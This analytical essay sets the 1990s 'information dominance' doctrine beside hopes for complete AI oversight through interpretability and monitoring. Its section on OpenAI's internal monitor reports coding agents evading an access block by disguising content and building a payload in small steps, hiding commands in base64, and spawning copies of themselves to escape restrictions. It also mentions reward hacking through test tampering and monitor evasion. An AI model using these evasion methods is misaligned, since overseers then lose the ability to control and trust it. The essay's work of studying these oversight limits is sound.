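# What the failure of military information dominance teaches about promises of complete AI oversight

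## Background: information dominance and the oversight of AI systems

Information dominance means knowing far more than the enemy about everything that matters in a war. US defence planners sought it from the early 1990s. Its keenest advocates expected that within a decade or two, sensors, computers and communications links would show commanders almost everything on a battlefield, and the Pentagon built much of that expectation into its plans for future forces. The wars that followed, above all the insurgency in Iraq after 2003, did not bear it out.

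Some people have a similar hope for artificial intelligence. The companies that build large AI models cannot fully explain why the models behave as they do. Some developers and researchers expect to compensate by learning to interpret the computation inside a model, or by recording and checking nearly everything it does. The most ambitious version of this hope is complete visibility, in which overseers would see everything about an AI system that is relevant to its safety.

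### The military doctrine, 1991 to 2003

The idea came from the Soviet Union. In the late 1970s Soviet military theorists, worried by American work on precision weapons, began to write about a "revolution in military affairs". They expected a modern army to join its sensors, command posts and long-range weapons into a single network, called a "reconnaissance-strike complex", that could hit important targets across a whole country at nearly the same time. Andrew Marshall had followed these writings for years as head of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compares American military strength with that of rivals. In 1991 he asked his military assistant, Andrew Krepinevich, to work out whether the Soviets were right.

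By then the Gulf War had given the question some urgency. Iraq, with the world's fourth largest army, had invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Early in 1991 an American-led coalition routed that army in six weeks, with only 100 hours of ground fighting. According to the Department of Defense's final report to Congress, *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992), Iraq lost roughly 3,800 tanks and the United States fifteen. The department credited a new generation of high-technology weapons, but also presidential leadership, good troops and long preparation, and it cautioned that the war was unique. Many people who drew lessons from the victory credited only the technology. In *Crack in the Foundation*, the Army lieutenant colonel Herbert McMaster (2003), one of the doctrine's harshest critics, quotes Colonel John Warden, the lead planner of the air campaign, who announced an era of "hyper-war" in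 which American forces could find an enemy at any hour and strike him precisely.

Krepinevich's own answer, *The Military-Technical Revolution*, circulated in the Pentagon in July 1992 and was published ten years later (Krepinevich, 2002). He agreed that a revolution had begun but put it at an early stage. He likened the Gulf War to the Battle of Cambrai in 1917, where massed tanks gave a first hint of the armoured warfare of the next world war. By "information dominance" he meant that US forces would know where the enemy's vital points lay, while the enemy would know little about theirs. He warned that decoys, weather and vegetation could get in the way, and that new equipment would bring a revolution only if armed forces also changed how they organised and fought. The label was later changed to "revolution in military affairs" because people took "military-technical revolution" to be about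 technology alone, but in McMaster's judgement the emphasis stayed on technology.

Admiral William Owens, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior group of officers, gave the revolution its most ambitious form. His introduction to Johnson and Libicki's *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge*, a National Defense University volume of October 1995, described a "system of systems". Sensors would watch a wide area in all weathers. Computers and communications would use what the sensors picked up to work out what was happening, and match each mission to the force best able to carry it out. Precise weapons and fast-moving troops would then act, and the sensors would pick up the effects, so that the next decision started from better knowledge than the last. Owens expected this system to produce dominant battlespace knowledge, a near-complete awareness of the area of fighting,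 including the enemy's plans. He thought the United States could finish the work early in the next century, perhaps decades before anyone else.

Less than a year later the doctrine became official guidance. In July 1996 General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, issued *Joint Vision 2010*, a template for the forces the services were to build over the next fifteen years. It set the goal of "full spectrum dominance", the ability to dominate an opponent in any kind of military operation, and made better information the basis for manoeuvre, strikes, protection and supply.

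Network-centric warfare followed in January 1998. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski, a naval aviator with a master's degree in computer systems management, and his co-author John Garstka set it out in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute. They leaned heavily on the experience of companies that had reorganised around computer networks, a habit of argument that the Marine colonel T. X. Hammes, in *War Isn't A Rational Business*, attacked. A later Pentagon booklet, the Office of Force Transformation's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, reduces the theory to a chain of four claims:

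- a well-networked force shares information better;
- sharing improves the information and gives everyone a common picture of the situation;
- the common picture lets units coordinate among themselves and speeds up command;
- missions therefore become far more effective.

Each link in the chain is an empirical claim about what people do with information in a war, and the office called the chain a working hypothesis.

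The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Vision 2020*, which General Henry Shelton signed in May 2000, was in some ways more careful than other writing on the subject at the time. It defines information superiority as a lead over the enemy in collecting, processing and passing on information. It also says that forces have to keep winning that lead, and that the lead does not by itself produce good decisions.

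Donald Rumsfeld, who became secretary of defence in 2001, adopted the programme under the name "transformation". That November he created the Office of Force Transformation and put Cebrowski in charge of it. The Department of Defense's press release, *Cebrowski Appointed as Director of Force Transformation* (2001), described network-centric warfare as one of the centrepieces of its plans. Two months later, according to Government Executive's *Rumsfeld makes the case for military transformation* (2002), Rumsfeld urged soldiers and civilian staff to think like venture capitalists, a week before the administration was due to ask Congress for a $48 billion increase in defence spending. In his planning guidance of April 2003, he called for "network-centric, distributed forces capable of rapid decision superiority".

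McMaster finished his critique that same month, as American troops were entering Baghdad. He based it on the ideas of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* (1832) American officers had studied closely since Vietnam. Clausewitz used "fog" to mean the uncertainty in which commanders have to act, which he thought covered three quarters of the things on which action in war depends. He used "friction" to mean the many small difficulties, such as a late message, a broken axle or a tired battalion, that make even a simple plan hard to carry out. McMaster granted that satellite navigation and digital maps had reduced the uncertainty a good deal. But he argued that much of it comes from sources that sensors cannot detect, among them politics, fear and an enemy who reacts, and that the Pentagon was planning as if near-certainty were coming.

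This is a little unfair to the two vision documents, which both concede that the fog of war will remain. McMaster knew about these concessions but thought they changed only the wording, from "perfect" to "near-perfect" intelligence, and not the plans. Events in Iraq supported his view. The invasion force quickly defeated Saddam Hussein's army, much as the doctrine promised, but then faced an insurgency among people it could not understand. Network-centric warfare "didn't exactly fail", as World Politics Review's *The Persistent Temptation of Network-Centric Warfare* puts it, but its idea of information dominance had been too simple.

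### How an AI model comes to behave as it does

An ordinary program does what a programmer wrote. If a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver, someone wrote the instructions for tipping. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the model Claude, uses this example in *The Urgency of Interpretability* to contrast ordinary programs with the large language models behind today's chatbots. He wrote in April 2025 that nobody could say precisely why such a model picks one word over another.

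A trained model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The software first splits the input, such as a question, into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers of arithmetic. In simplified form, a layer takes a list *a* and produces a new list *f*(*Wa*), where *W* is that layer's table of weights and *f* is a simple fixed function. The last layer gives a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. The numbers computed between input and output are the model's activations, which, unlike the weights, change with the text.

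A model's weights start out random, and a training program, rather than a person, adjusts them. The program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual next token, and shifts the weights very slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After an enormous number of these corrections, the model writes fluently. Further training then rewards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Developers choose the data, the general design and the rewards, but training produces the procedures the model uses to translate a poem or repair a program. Amodei quotes his colleague Chris Olah, who says such systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares the work to raising a plant. The grower provides water, light and a trellis but cannot predict the plant's exact shape.

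This leaves room for misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or uses means that its developers or users did not intend. Training rewards what developers measure, which may not be exactly what they want. For example, a model rewarded whenever a program passes its tests may learn to write good programs or to tamper with the tests, since both score well. Amodei argues that developers cannot meaningfully predict such behaviour, and will struggle to rule it out, as long as they do not understand the mechanisms inside the model.

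Misalignment matters more once a model can act as well as answer questions. An agent is a model that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model responds with the next command. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before an answer or an action. This reasoning affects what the model writes next, because the model computes each new token from all the text so far. But that computation takes place in the model's activations, and nothing guarantees that the written reasoning describes it fully or accurately.

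### Reading internals and watching conduct

Overseers of such a system can look in two places. Interpretability researchers look inside it, recording activations while the model works to try to find out which patterns correspond to which concepts and how one pattern leads to another. Amodei hopes this will mature into something like an MRI scan for AI that would detect faults such as a tendency to deceive.

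The alternative is to watch a model's behavior. Developers run staged tests before releasing a model, and afterwards they can log the commands an agent issues. Busy agents produce more logs than people can read, so developers use a monitor, usually another AI model, to review an agent's actions and reasoning and flag suspicious cases. The chain of thought also counts as behavior, although it seems to show the model's internal workings, because it is text the model outputs. A monitor has no more access to the computation behind that text than a human reader has.

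An AI system's conduct is easy to read because it is in plain language or ordinary computer code, but a deceptive system would deceive through its conduct. Amodei likens relying on behaviour alone to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists, which may teach the questioner something but is plainly unreliable. Activations, the system's internal numerical values, are not written for a reader, which makes them very hard to read. A developer can store every one of them and still understand little of what they mean.

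Owens's design ran from sensors through understanding to action, and AI oversight needs much the same sequence. Overseers have to record what a system does, notice the part that matters, understand it, judge what the system will do next, and intervene while it can still help. Enthusiasts for information dominance in the 1990s tended to treat progress at the start of that sequence as progress in all of it. AI developers have an advantage that no general had, because the systems they watch usually run on machines they control. How far does that advantage extend beyond recording? At which of the points where the promise of complete visibility failed in war, if any, does it also fail for AI?

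## What complete visibility was said to mean

### The military claim

The Pentagon never settled on one meaning for "information superiority". McMaster collects three from official publications. One is the capability to gather, process and distribute information without interruption while exploiting an enemy's ability to do the same. Another requires only "an imbalance in one's favor in the information domain", so an army that knows very little has information superiority if its enemy knows less. The most demanding is the degree of dominance that "permits the conduct of operations without effective opposition", which comes close to defining superiority as winning. In *Understanding Information Age Warfare*, Alberts, Garstka and colleagues (2001), who advocated the doctrine, admitted that definitions "abound" and thought it too early to fix one.

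Dominant battlespace knowledge was a bigger claim. McMaster quotes a definition that combines awareness of everything in a defined area that bears on a decision with the ability to predict, "with a very high degree of confidence", the enemy's next actions and the outcome of the fighting. The area was often a square 200 nautical miles on a side, about the size of Greece. In *Technology and War*, the military historian Murray (2015) remembered the claim as being able to see and understand everything in such a square and destroy enemy forces there at will. Awareness is very different from prediction, however, because a commander whose radar has found every tank in the square may still not know whether or when they will attack.

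Owens sometimes made the claim in its strongest form. In January 1995 he expected that American forces would soon "see and understand everything on the battlefield". Seven months later he dismissed people who expected the fog of war to last because, he said, "I know quite a lot about these programs". McMaster takes both remarks from an earlier article by Murray, a critic of the doctrine, so Owens's own publications are better evidence. In his introduction to Johnson and Libicki's volume, he predicted a widening gap between American forces and any opponent in "awareness and understanding of everything of military significance". This awareness would include even the networks the enemy used to carry out his plans, and would make the matching of missions to units "near perfect". Owens was no more cautious in his later book, *Lifting the Fog of War*, where he promised commanders a view of "everything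 of military significance in the combat zone" and a better understanding of the enemy's intentions.

The services took up the predictive half with enthusiasm. In 2002 the Air Force announced "predictive battlespace awareness", which was to "eliminate surprise", and the Navy expected to foresee enemy actions days or weeks ahead. McMaster thought such claims refuted themselves, because a doctrine that depends on reading an enemy commander's mind in the middle of a war requires clairvoyance. Official policy also held, in the historian John Ferris's summary, that this knowledge would give units more freedom and those at the top more power.

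Owens answered his critics. Some said a thinking enemy would find ways round the technology, and he replied that better-informed forces would also learn and adapt faster. Others worried about hackers, but he thought the system had so many overlapping parts that it would degrade slowly instead of collapsing. He granted that troops are harder to find in jungle or in the middle of Mogadishu than in open desert, but saw no reason to stop looking. Most importantly, he wrote that the system of systems "does not promise perfection" but would reduce fog and friction enough to give the United States a "radically better edge" over any opponent that lacked one.

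This is a reasonable standard for winning battles. A general with an edge can miss a tenth of the enemy's tanks and still win, because the other side is missing more. An edge is much less useful for preventing a single disastrous act. If a company's AI agent could do irreversible damage in one step, catching nine attempts in ten is little comfort. Anyone who applies Owens's hedge to AI therefore has to say how much visibility is enough, which he never had to do.

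Other contributors to the 1995 volume were less sure than Owens. Lieutenant General Ervin Rokke, president of the National Defense University, wrote in the foreword that American forces might come to see "almost everything worth seeing", and then asked how they would understand what they saw. Martin Libicki calculated that one image of the 200-mile square, in eight spectral bands and at a resolution of ten centimetres, would take almost a hundred trillion bytes, and it would be out of date as soon as something moved. Sensors would have to discard most of what they picked up and report only what seemed interesting, which would leave openings for surprise. Libicki also doubted that images would reveal intent. A sensor might pick out a pickup truck from a great distance, but nobody could tell from the image whether the people inside were armed and hostile. An enemy who understood this would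 use pickups, keep to cities and forests, and hide among ordinary traffic.

Paul Bracken worried that a network passing information directly from unit to unit would also pass on false reports, and that spare connections would only help them spread. David Alberts, later the lead author of *Understanding Information Age Warfare*, wrote that "total" awareness was unattainable and warned against relying on the technology at the expense of firepower. So several of the objections that critics raised after the invasion of Iraq had been in print for eight years, in the same volume as Owens's introduction.

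### From "perfect" to "near-perfect"

The doubts changed the wording of the doctrine more than they changed the plans. Alberts's chapter is a small example. Five pages after ruling out total awareness, he envisions commanders deciding with near "perfect" information, and then computers making many of those decisions and commanders having smaller staffs. Someone who took the earlier statement seriously would probably want to keep more of the staff.

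McMaster found the same habit in official documents. When critics attacked the idea of perfect intelligence, its supporters wrote "near-perfect", coined a new term, or said that the necessary technology was still on its way. *Joint Vision 2010* paired its concession about the fog of war with a promise to make the battlespace "considerably more transparent". By early 2003 some of the officers drafting a new concept for joint operations were sceptical enough to cut its boldest lines, including a claim that "robust intelligence" would let commanders "anticipate the unexpected". A later draft kept the term "robust intelligence" but dropped the definition. The officers could not remove the underlying assumption that American forces would have information superiority.

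Meanwhile the Army had reorganised its divisions, cutting a quarter of their heavy close-combat units on the theory that a division that knew where the enemy was could destroy him from a distance. It then checked the design in computer exercises that gave the division near-perfect intelligence, which was the assumption that most needed testing. According to Murray, Rumsfeld and his advisers largely shared this vision, so they tried to keep the ground force that invaded Iraq as small as possible.

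A qualifier matters only if it would change someone's plans. If the Army had expected intelligence to be good but patchy, it would have kept more tanks for the days when the intelligence was wrong. "Near-perfect" led to no such precaution, so the phrase is hard to count as a concession that the intelligence would have gaps.

### Amodei's claim and its critics

The claims in Amodei's essay of April 2025 also vary in strength. In the strongest, he says that Anthropic and the wider field have been trying for years to build the equivalent of a very precise MRI that "would fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model", which would mean complete or nearly complete visibility. He claims less when he describes how developers would use such a tool. They would run a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, such as a tendency to lie, a drive for power or a vulnerability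 to jailbreaks (inputs that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions). Anthropic's stated goal is that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

The goal is about detection, so a developer could meet it without being able to explain a problem or fix it. It also covers only "most" problems, which could leave out the serious ones if the mild ones are the easiest to find. Amodei's own forecast is slower than the goal. He would "bet strongly in favor" of interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. On those dates, such AI would exist several years before interpretability could reliably diagnose its problems.

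His optimism rests on recent methods for finding features, which are patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts people can recognise. Researchers had hoped that each neuron, meaning a single number among the activations, would stand for one concept. Most neurons turned out to respond to a jumble of unrelated ones, because a model can hold more concepts than it has neurons if it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers call this superposition. To untangle it, they train a second, simpler network known as a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites the activations at some point in the model, a list of numbers *a*, as a weighted sum:

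*a* ≈ *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a fixed pattern, and each *s* is the strength of that pattern in the current text. Training pushes almost all the strengths to zero, so a few patterns account for any given passage. Many of the patterns then match a recognisable idea. Amodei mentions one for hedging or hesitating, and one for genres of music that express discontent. But the sum only approximates *a*, so part of *a* remains unexplained.

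Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case they had found at most about three per cent. Researchers have also traced some circuits, in which features trigger one another. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers one for Austin. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, but people had so far found only a small number by hand.

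Amodei asks "So what?" even of knowing every concept and every circuit in a model, and admits that the practical work would still remain to be done. His main evidence of practical use is an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some making good use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was a flaw to find, and it is unclear how much the tools contributed.

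His hedges have more substance than Owens's. He writes that interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because every advance makes it easier to diagnose some problems, and he does not regard it as the only safeguard. He also compares it to a hidden exam and says developers should be very reluctant to train a model on what the interpretability tools show, since the model might then appear to be free of problems when it isn't. Following that advice would change what a developer does, whereas the Pentagon never had to change anything because of Owens's qualifier "near-perfect".

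Some of the doubts about the programme come from within interpretability research. People usually argue for looking inside a model because a deceptive AI could fake its behaviour but would find it much harder to fake its computation. The sceptics accept the point about behaviour but ask why people do not hold internal methods to the same standard. Even if no model hides anything, superposition is still a problem, and the tools for untangling it make errors of their own. The sceptics conclude that, without a substantial breakthrough, neither looking inside a model nor watching its behaviour will be highly reliable against an AI far more capable than its overseers. Part of their reasoning applies beyond AI, since people seldom have grounds for great confidence about a complicated property of a complicated system in situations they cannot foresee.

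Interpretability is still worth pursuing. Internal methods could be very useful on models that are powerful but not superhuman, and they may catch things that external methods miss, which is a reason to use several imperfect safeguards together. Defenders of the ambitious programme can reply that today's methods are a poor guide to what will exist once AI systems do much of the research themselves. They may be right, but that is hard to plan on, and advocates of information dominance used to say much the same about the next generation of sensors.

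### Breaking visibility into links

Words like "awareness" and "visibility" cover several abilities. Alberts and colleagues separated these abilities more carefully than most. In their scheme, sensors collect data about the physical world, and the data become information when someone puts them in context. People then draw conclusions, become aware of the situation, understand where it is heading, decide and act. Observations can be lost along the way because nobody retrieves them or because they do not fit what a person already believes.

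A shorter chain will do for the oversight of AI. If P stands for probability, the chance that overseers stop a harmful act is:

P(stopped) = P(recorded) × P(flagged, if recorded) × P(understood, if flagged) × P(stopped in time, if understood)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer records 99.9% of what its agents do, flags 90% of the harmful acts in the record, correctly understands 80% of those it flags, and stops 90% of those it understands. It then stops about 65% of harmful acts. Recording the missing 0.1% would add less than a tenth of a percentage point, while raising understanding from 80% to 90% would add eight points. The overall rate can't exceed the lowest of the four rates, so a developer can truthfully claim to record almost everything and still fail to stop a third of harmful acts. The chance of stopping every harmful act also falls as the number of attempts grows.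 If overseers have a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, they have only a 37% chance of stopping all of 100.

*War's Coming Digital Fog* (Schrage, 2001), a review of Owens's book, describes a case where the later links failed. In April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The crew of an AWACS radar plane had the kind of wide, detailed view that Owens wanted for everyone. But the helicopters' identification equipment apparently did not work, an experienced pilot misidentified them, and the AWACS crew had seldom trained as a team. Schrage also points out that people with good data can still disagree. Financial traders see much the same information at the same moment, yet some buy while others sell. Two people who review the same suspicious transcript from an AI agent may likewise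 disagree about whether it shows sabotage or a clumsy attempt to finish the job.

The formula counts only what overseers achieve by watching. It excludes safeguards such as automatic blocks, which can stop acts that nobody understands, and locked doors, which can stop acts that nobody records. It also leaves out false alarms, although overseers who flag everything soon run out of time to understand what they have flagged. Its factors are averages over all harmful acts, but an agent is likely to conceal the serious ones, and concealment may lower several factors at once for those acts.

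Prediction is a separate claim, because it concerns acts nobody has seen yet. An overseer could do well on every link and still not know what the system will do next month, or in a setting nobody has tried. Owens explicitly included prediction, and Amodei implies it, since finding a tendency to seek power is useful mainly as a forecast of what the model would do if it had the opportunity. On the military side, Alberts and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had fully valid and reliable models for forecasting how people and organisations behave.

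### The argument by analogy

Amodei does not discuss the military precedent, and McMaster wrote long before there was an AI case to set beside it. An argument from one to the other has to draw on both literatures, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Advocates in both fields hold that overseers will come to know nearly everything that matters within some domain.
2. In war, better recording did not bring comparable gains in noticing, understanding, predicting and acting, and the promise failed for that reason.
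3. Overseers of AI need the same abilities, and recording is again the easy part.
4. An AI system, like an enemy, can change what its watchers see.
5. People who expect complete visibility give up protection that they would otherwise keep.
6. Therefore developers who plan on complete visibility will find, as the Pentagon did, that they know less than they planned for and have too little to fall back on.

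AI developers may not hold the strong view. Amodei's goal is to detect most problems, so an argument against complete visibility does not refute him. But Owens disclaimed perfection too, so a disclaimer is weak evidence that someone rejects the strong view. The better test is whether developers make decisions that would be sensible only if the strong view were true. If they make none, the argument does not apply to them.

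Murray blames the trouble in Iraq on a shortage of troops as well as on intelligence organisations that lacked the necessary languages and cultural understanding. If the shortage was the main cause, the war is weak evidence about the limits of information. But the two explanations overlap, because on his account faith in the technology was a reason for sending so few troops. An advocate might also say that the sensors of 2003 were not good enough. Better ones would have helped if the gaps had been in recording, but they would not have helped much against an insurgent whose intentions no sensor can pick up.

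The inference from armies to AI would fail if overseers of AI could strengthen the later links in ways that generals can't. To some extent they surely can, because a developer can put a model through nearly the same situation a thousand times, which no army can do with an enemy in battle. How much this helps depends on the measured performance of each link.

The comparison with an enemy looks like the weakest premise, but it does not require hostility. Insurgents in Iraq wanted to defeat the people watching them, and a language model may not. A model rewarded for passing inspections may still become good at passing them, whether or not it has anything like a motive. The premise fails if developers keep their monitoring tools out of the training process and the model does not learn to recognise them in some other way.

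Amodei treats interpretability as one technique among several. But *Joint Vision 2010* also acknowledged that the fog of war would remain, and the Army still cut its heavy units. The premise that AI developers will give up other safeguards would be false if they kept the same ones in place however well their interpretability research seemed to be going.

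## Recording everything and noticing what matters

To stop a harmful act, overseers first have to record it and then notice it. Coverage is the share of a system's activity that a person or program records and examines. The detection rate is the share of harmful acts within that covered activity that the monitor flags. Either can be high while the other is low. If a guard watches every aisle of a shop on camera but cannot tell a shoplifter from a customer putting away a phone, coverage is complete but the detection rate is near zero. An auditor who checks one invoice in a hundred and spots every forgery among them has 1% coverage and a 100% detection rate.

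Coverage is also much easier to measure than detection. A developer can divide the number of sessions its monitor read by the number that took place. To measure detection, it would have to know how many harmful cases there were, including those nobody noticed. In war, the equivalent number sometimes becomes known because undetected enemies open fire.

### Operation Anaconda

Early in 2002, a few months after the Taliban lost power in Afghanistan, US intelligence found a large group of enemy fighters in the Shah-i-Kot valley. Commanders planned to attack them in March with two American infantry battalions and a force of Afghan and other allied troops. The battlefield measured ten kilometres by ten, so Owens's 200-mile square would have held almost 1,400 battlefields of that size. For two weeks before the attack, according to McMaster, the Americans watched the area with every available means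 of surveillance, including satellites, drones and equipment for intercepting signals. Drones flew over each helicopter landing zone four times.

Conditions for testing dominant battlespace knowledge could hardly have been more favourable, yet surveillance found fewer than half of the al Qaeda positions that American troops eventually identified. McMaster says at least 350 fighters went undetected. On 2 March helicopters landed infantry almost on top of positions that nobody had spotted. Enemy fire pinned down the battalion and brigade command posts, disabled the attack helicopters that came to help, and forced commanders to cancel the second lift of troops. Some units could not evacuate their wounded until the following night. The infantry had no artillery because planners had assumed that surveillance and precise air strikes would be enough. The Americans recovered and went on the offensive,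 more because of small-unit skill and close air support than because of what they had known beforehand.

The sensors covered nearly the whole valley but detected fewer than half of the fighters' positions. American troops discovered most of the positions by advancing until someone fired at them. The true detection rate may have been even lower, since the count leaves out positions nobody ever found. Some fighters sat under overhanging rock, where a photographer standing almost on top of them could not see them. Others moved in small groups, dressed like the local herdsmen, and fighters who kept off the radio left little to intercept.

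The failure was probably not due only to the mountains or the sensors of the day. McMaster cites a study in which RAND, a research institute that works for the US military, assumed that every emerging technology would work perfectly by 2020. RAND still concluded that finding ground forces that hid, dispersed and mixed with other people would "be difficult if not impossible". Cover is common outside Afghanistan too. On one Normandy battlefield of 1944, woods and buildings take up only 26% of the land but are so scattered that more than 80% of the one-kilometre squares contain some.

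American observers had done far better the previous October, when they spotted Taliban positions from eight to ten kilometres away. The Taliban were sitting on ridge crests, outlined against the sky. A detection rate depends on the target as much as on the sensor, so the Americans could not use their success against careless fighters to predict how many careful ones they would find.

### The hunt for Scud launchers

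In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition also made the opposite mistake of reporting many targets that were not there. Iraq was firing Scud missiles at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain from launchers mounted on large trucks, and coalition aircraft circled over the parts of the desert where commanders expected to find them. *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (Rosenau, 2001) recounts that aircrews saw mobile launchers on 42 occasions but could locate the target precisely enough to release weapons on only eight. On radar and infrared, a launcher looked almost exactly like any other truck, and the Iraqis had deployed convincing decoys, some of them made in East Germany.

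Aircrews nonetheless reported hitting about 100 mobile launchers. Most of these, and possibly all, were decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like Scuds on sensors, according to the US Defense Department's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents*. The total should have looked odd at the time, because American intelligence had estimated Iraq's entire stock at 36 when the war began. That estimate was probably too low, but it was unlikely to be low by a factor of three.

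Defenders of the hunt argued that it kept the launch crews on the run even if it destroyed few launchers. Launches fell from 4.7 missiles a day in the first week to 1.5 a day after that. The argument is fair in principle, but Rosenau notes that launches picked up again in the last week of the war. British and American special forces also searched western Iraq on the ground, but could not work in the far south, where there were too many Iraqi troops. After the first week Iraq fired from the south at about the same rate as from the west, so the ground search, at least, seems to have made little difference.

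### OpenAI's monitor

A company that monitors its own AI agents starts with a large advantage over a pilot above the Iraqi desert, because every command an agent issues and every reply it gets is already text on a computer. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, meaning the programming work that agents do for its staff. These agents are a sensitive case because they can access some company systems and read the code for the safeguards that restrain them.

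According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's most powerful models, read each session in full after it ended. This included messages from the user, developer and agent, as well as the agent's chain of thought, its tool calls and their results. The monitor assigned each suspicious session a category and severity, then sent it to people for review. In five months it read tens of millions of sessions. No real session reached the highest severity, which OpenAI reserved for things like coherent scheming. About 1,000 reached moderate severity, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system.

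The monitor found real misbehaviour. One agent met an "Access is denied" message and tried to get round it by disguising suspicious content and assembling a payload in small steps, none of which looked alarming alone. It then settled for a permitted method. Other agents rewrote commands in base64, an encoding people cannot read at a glance, or started more copies of themselves to escape a restriction. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged the first agent, and rewriting them made such incidents rarer but did not end them.

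All this shows that the monitor caught incidents, including some that staff would probably have missed, but not what share of incidents it caught. OpenAI's main evidence on that share was that the monitor had flagged every incident that employees separately reported through internal channels.

The comparison resembles how biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If employees' reports were a random sample of all misbehaviour, the monitor's success with them would be a good estimate of its success overall. But employees are likely to see and report the blatant cases, which are also the easiest for a monitor to catch. The number of reports matters too. If employees had reported 20 incidents, for instance, a monitor that missed one case in ten would still have about one chance in eight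 of catching them all.

One critic told OpenAI that employees' reports were a low bar and asked how the monitor would cope with attacks designed to evade it. An OpenAI researcher who works on the system replied that the model would have to come up with such an attack itself. OpenAI's models currently reveal much of their reasoning in their chains of thought and seem unable to control what they write there, so a monitor should detect a model considering an attack. The researcher added that training models to obscure their reasoning and deliberately attacking the monitor were now high priorities.

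That is a sensible reason to expect a high detection rate against deliberate evasion, as long as models keep reasoning so openly. It is still a prediction, and it applies less well to an agent that does damage through a misunderstanding, because such an agent has no plan to reveal. OpenAI had also run a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes. The monitor caught every attempt, although the company acknowledged that the test was easier than real work in several respects. OpenAI could state its coverage to a tenth of a percentage point, but it acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real, open-ended traffic.

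### Ten million sessions

As a hypothetical example, suppose a company's agents complete 10 million sessions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor reads 99.9% of the sessions, flags 90% of the harmful ones it reads, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 90 harmful sessions and 9,990 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real. At ten minutes an alert, one reviewer would need about 42 working weeks to review them all.

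The false alarms come from the sheer number of harmless sessions, which outnumber the harmful ones by almost 100,000 to one. If *p* is the share of covered sessions that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alerts that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *d*, as the second and third rows of this table show.

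| Illustrative case | Harmful sessions flagged | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| Detection rate raised to 100% | 100 | 9,990 | 1.0% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.01% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| Half the harmful sessions fall outside coverage | 45 | 9,990 | 0.4% |
| All the harmful sessions fall outside coverage | 0 | 9,990 | 0% |

OpenAI's reviewers had a much lighter load than this. The monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts from tens of millions of sessions, or fewer than one in 10,000, so its false-alarm rate at that severity must have been at least ten times lower than the 0.1% in the example. The low count could mean that the monitor was very good at telling harmful sessions from harmless ones, or that it flagged only the glaring cases. Any developer can reduce the number of alerts by requiring stronger evidence for each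 and accepting more misses.

The last two rows concern the uncovered 0.1%, which in this example is 10,000 sessions and could include all 100 harmful ones. If it did, the monitor would catch none of them, and the company could still truthfully report 99.9% coverage. Its reviewers would work through almost as many alerts as before, find nothing wrong, and perhaps conclude that the agents were behaving well. Coverage equals the chance of recording a harmful act only if harmful acts are spread evenly over everything the agents do.

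Gaps in coverage seldom fall at random. In Iraq, ground teams could not search the far south because Iraqi forces were strong there, and the missiles fired at Saudi Arabia came from that area. OpenAI's gap consisted mainly of bespoke and local setups, which differ from the standard ones and may lack some of their safeguards. An agent with something to hide would also have reason to prefer these setups. Nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that misbehaviour was concentrated there, and the company said it was working to close the gap. Closing it would be worth much more than the 0.1% figure suggests.

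### Noticing inside a model

Overseers can record all of a model's activations, but they then have to find the few that matter among billions. Superposition still makes this difficult, although the most frequently quoted measure of progress, the 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, is now out of date.

A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by letting concepts share activations. For example, it can make one activation positive when a text is in French and negative when the text mentions a dog. A method that looks only at positive values can then detect French, and the same approach with negative values detects dogs. The two signals partly cancel when a French text mentions a dog, but if each concept appears independently in 1% of texts, that happens in only one text in 10,000, so the model loses very little. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues,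 2026) shows that as two such concepts become rarer, this method gets closer to recovering both perfectly. A simpler method that can only multiply the activation and add a constant always loses at least half of the variation in each. Real models share thousands of activations among far more concepts, each of which overlaps slightly with many others.

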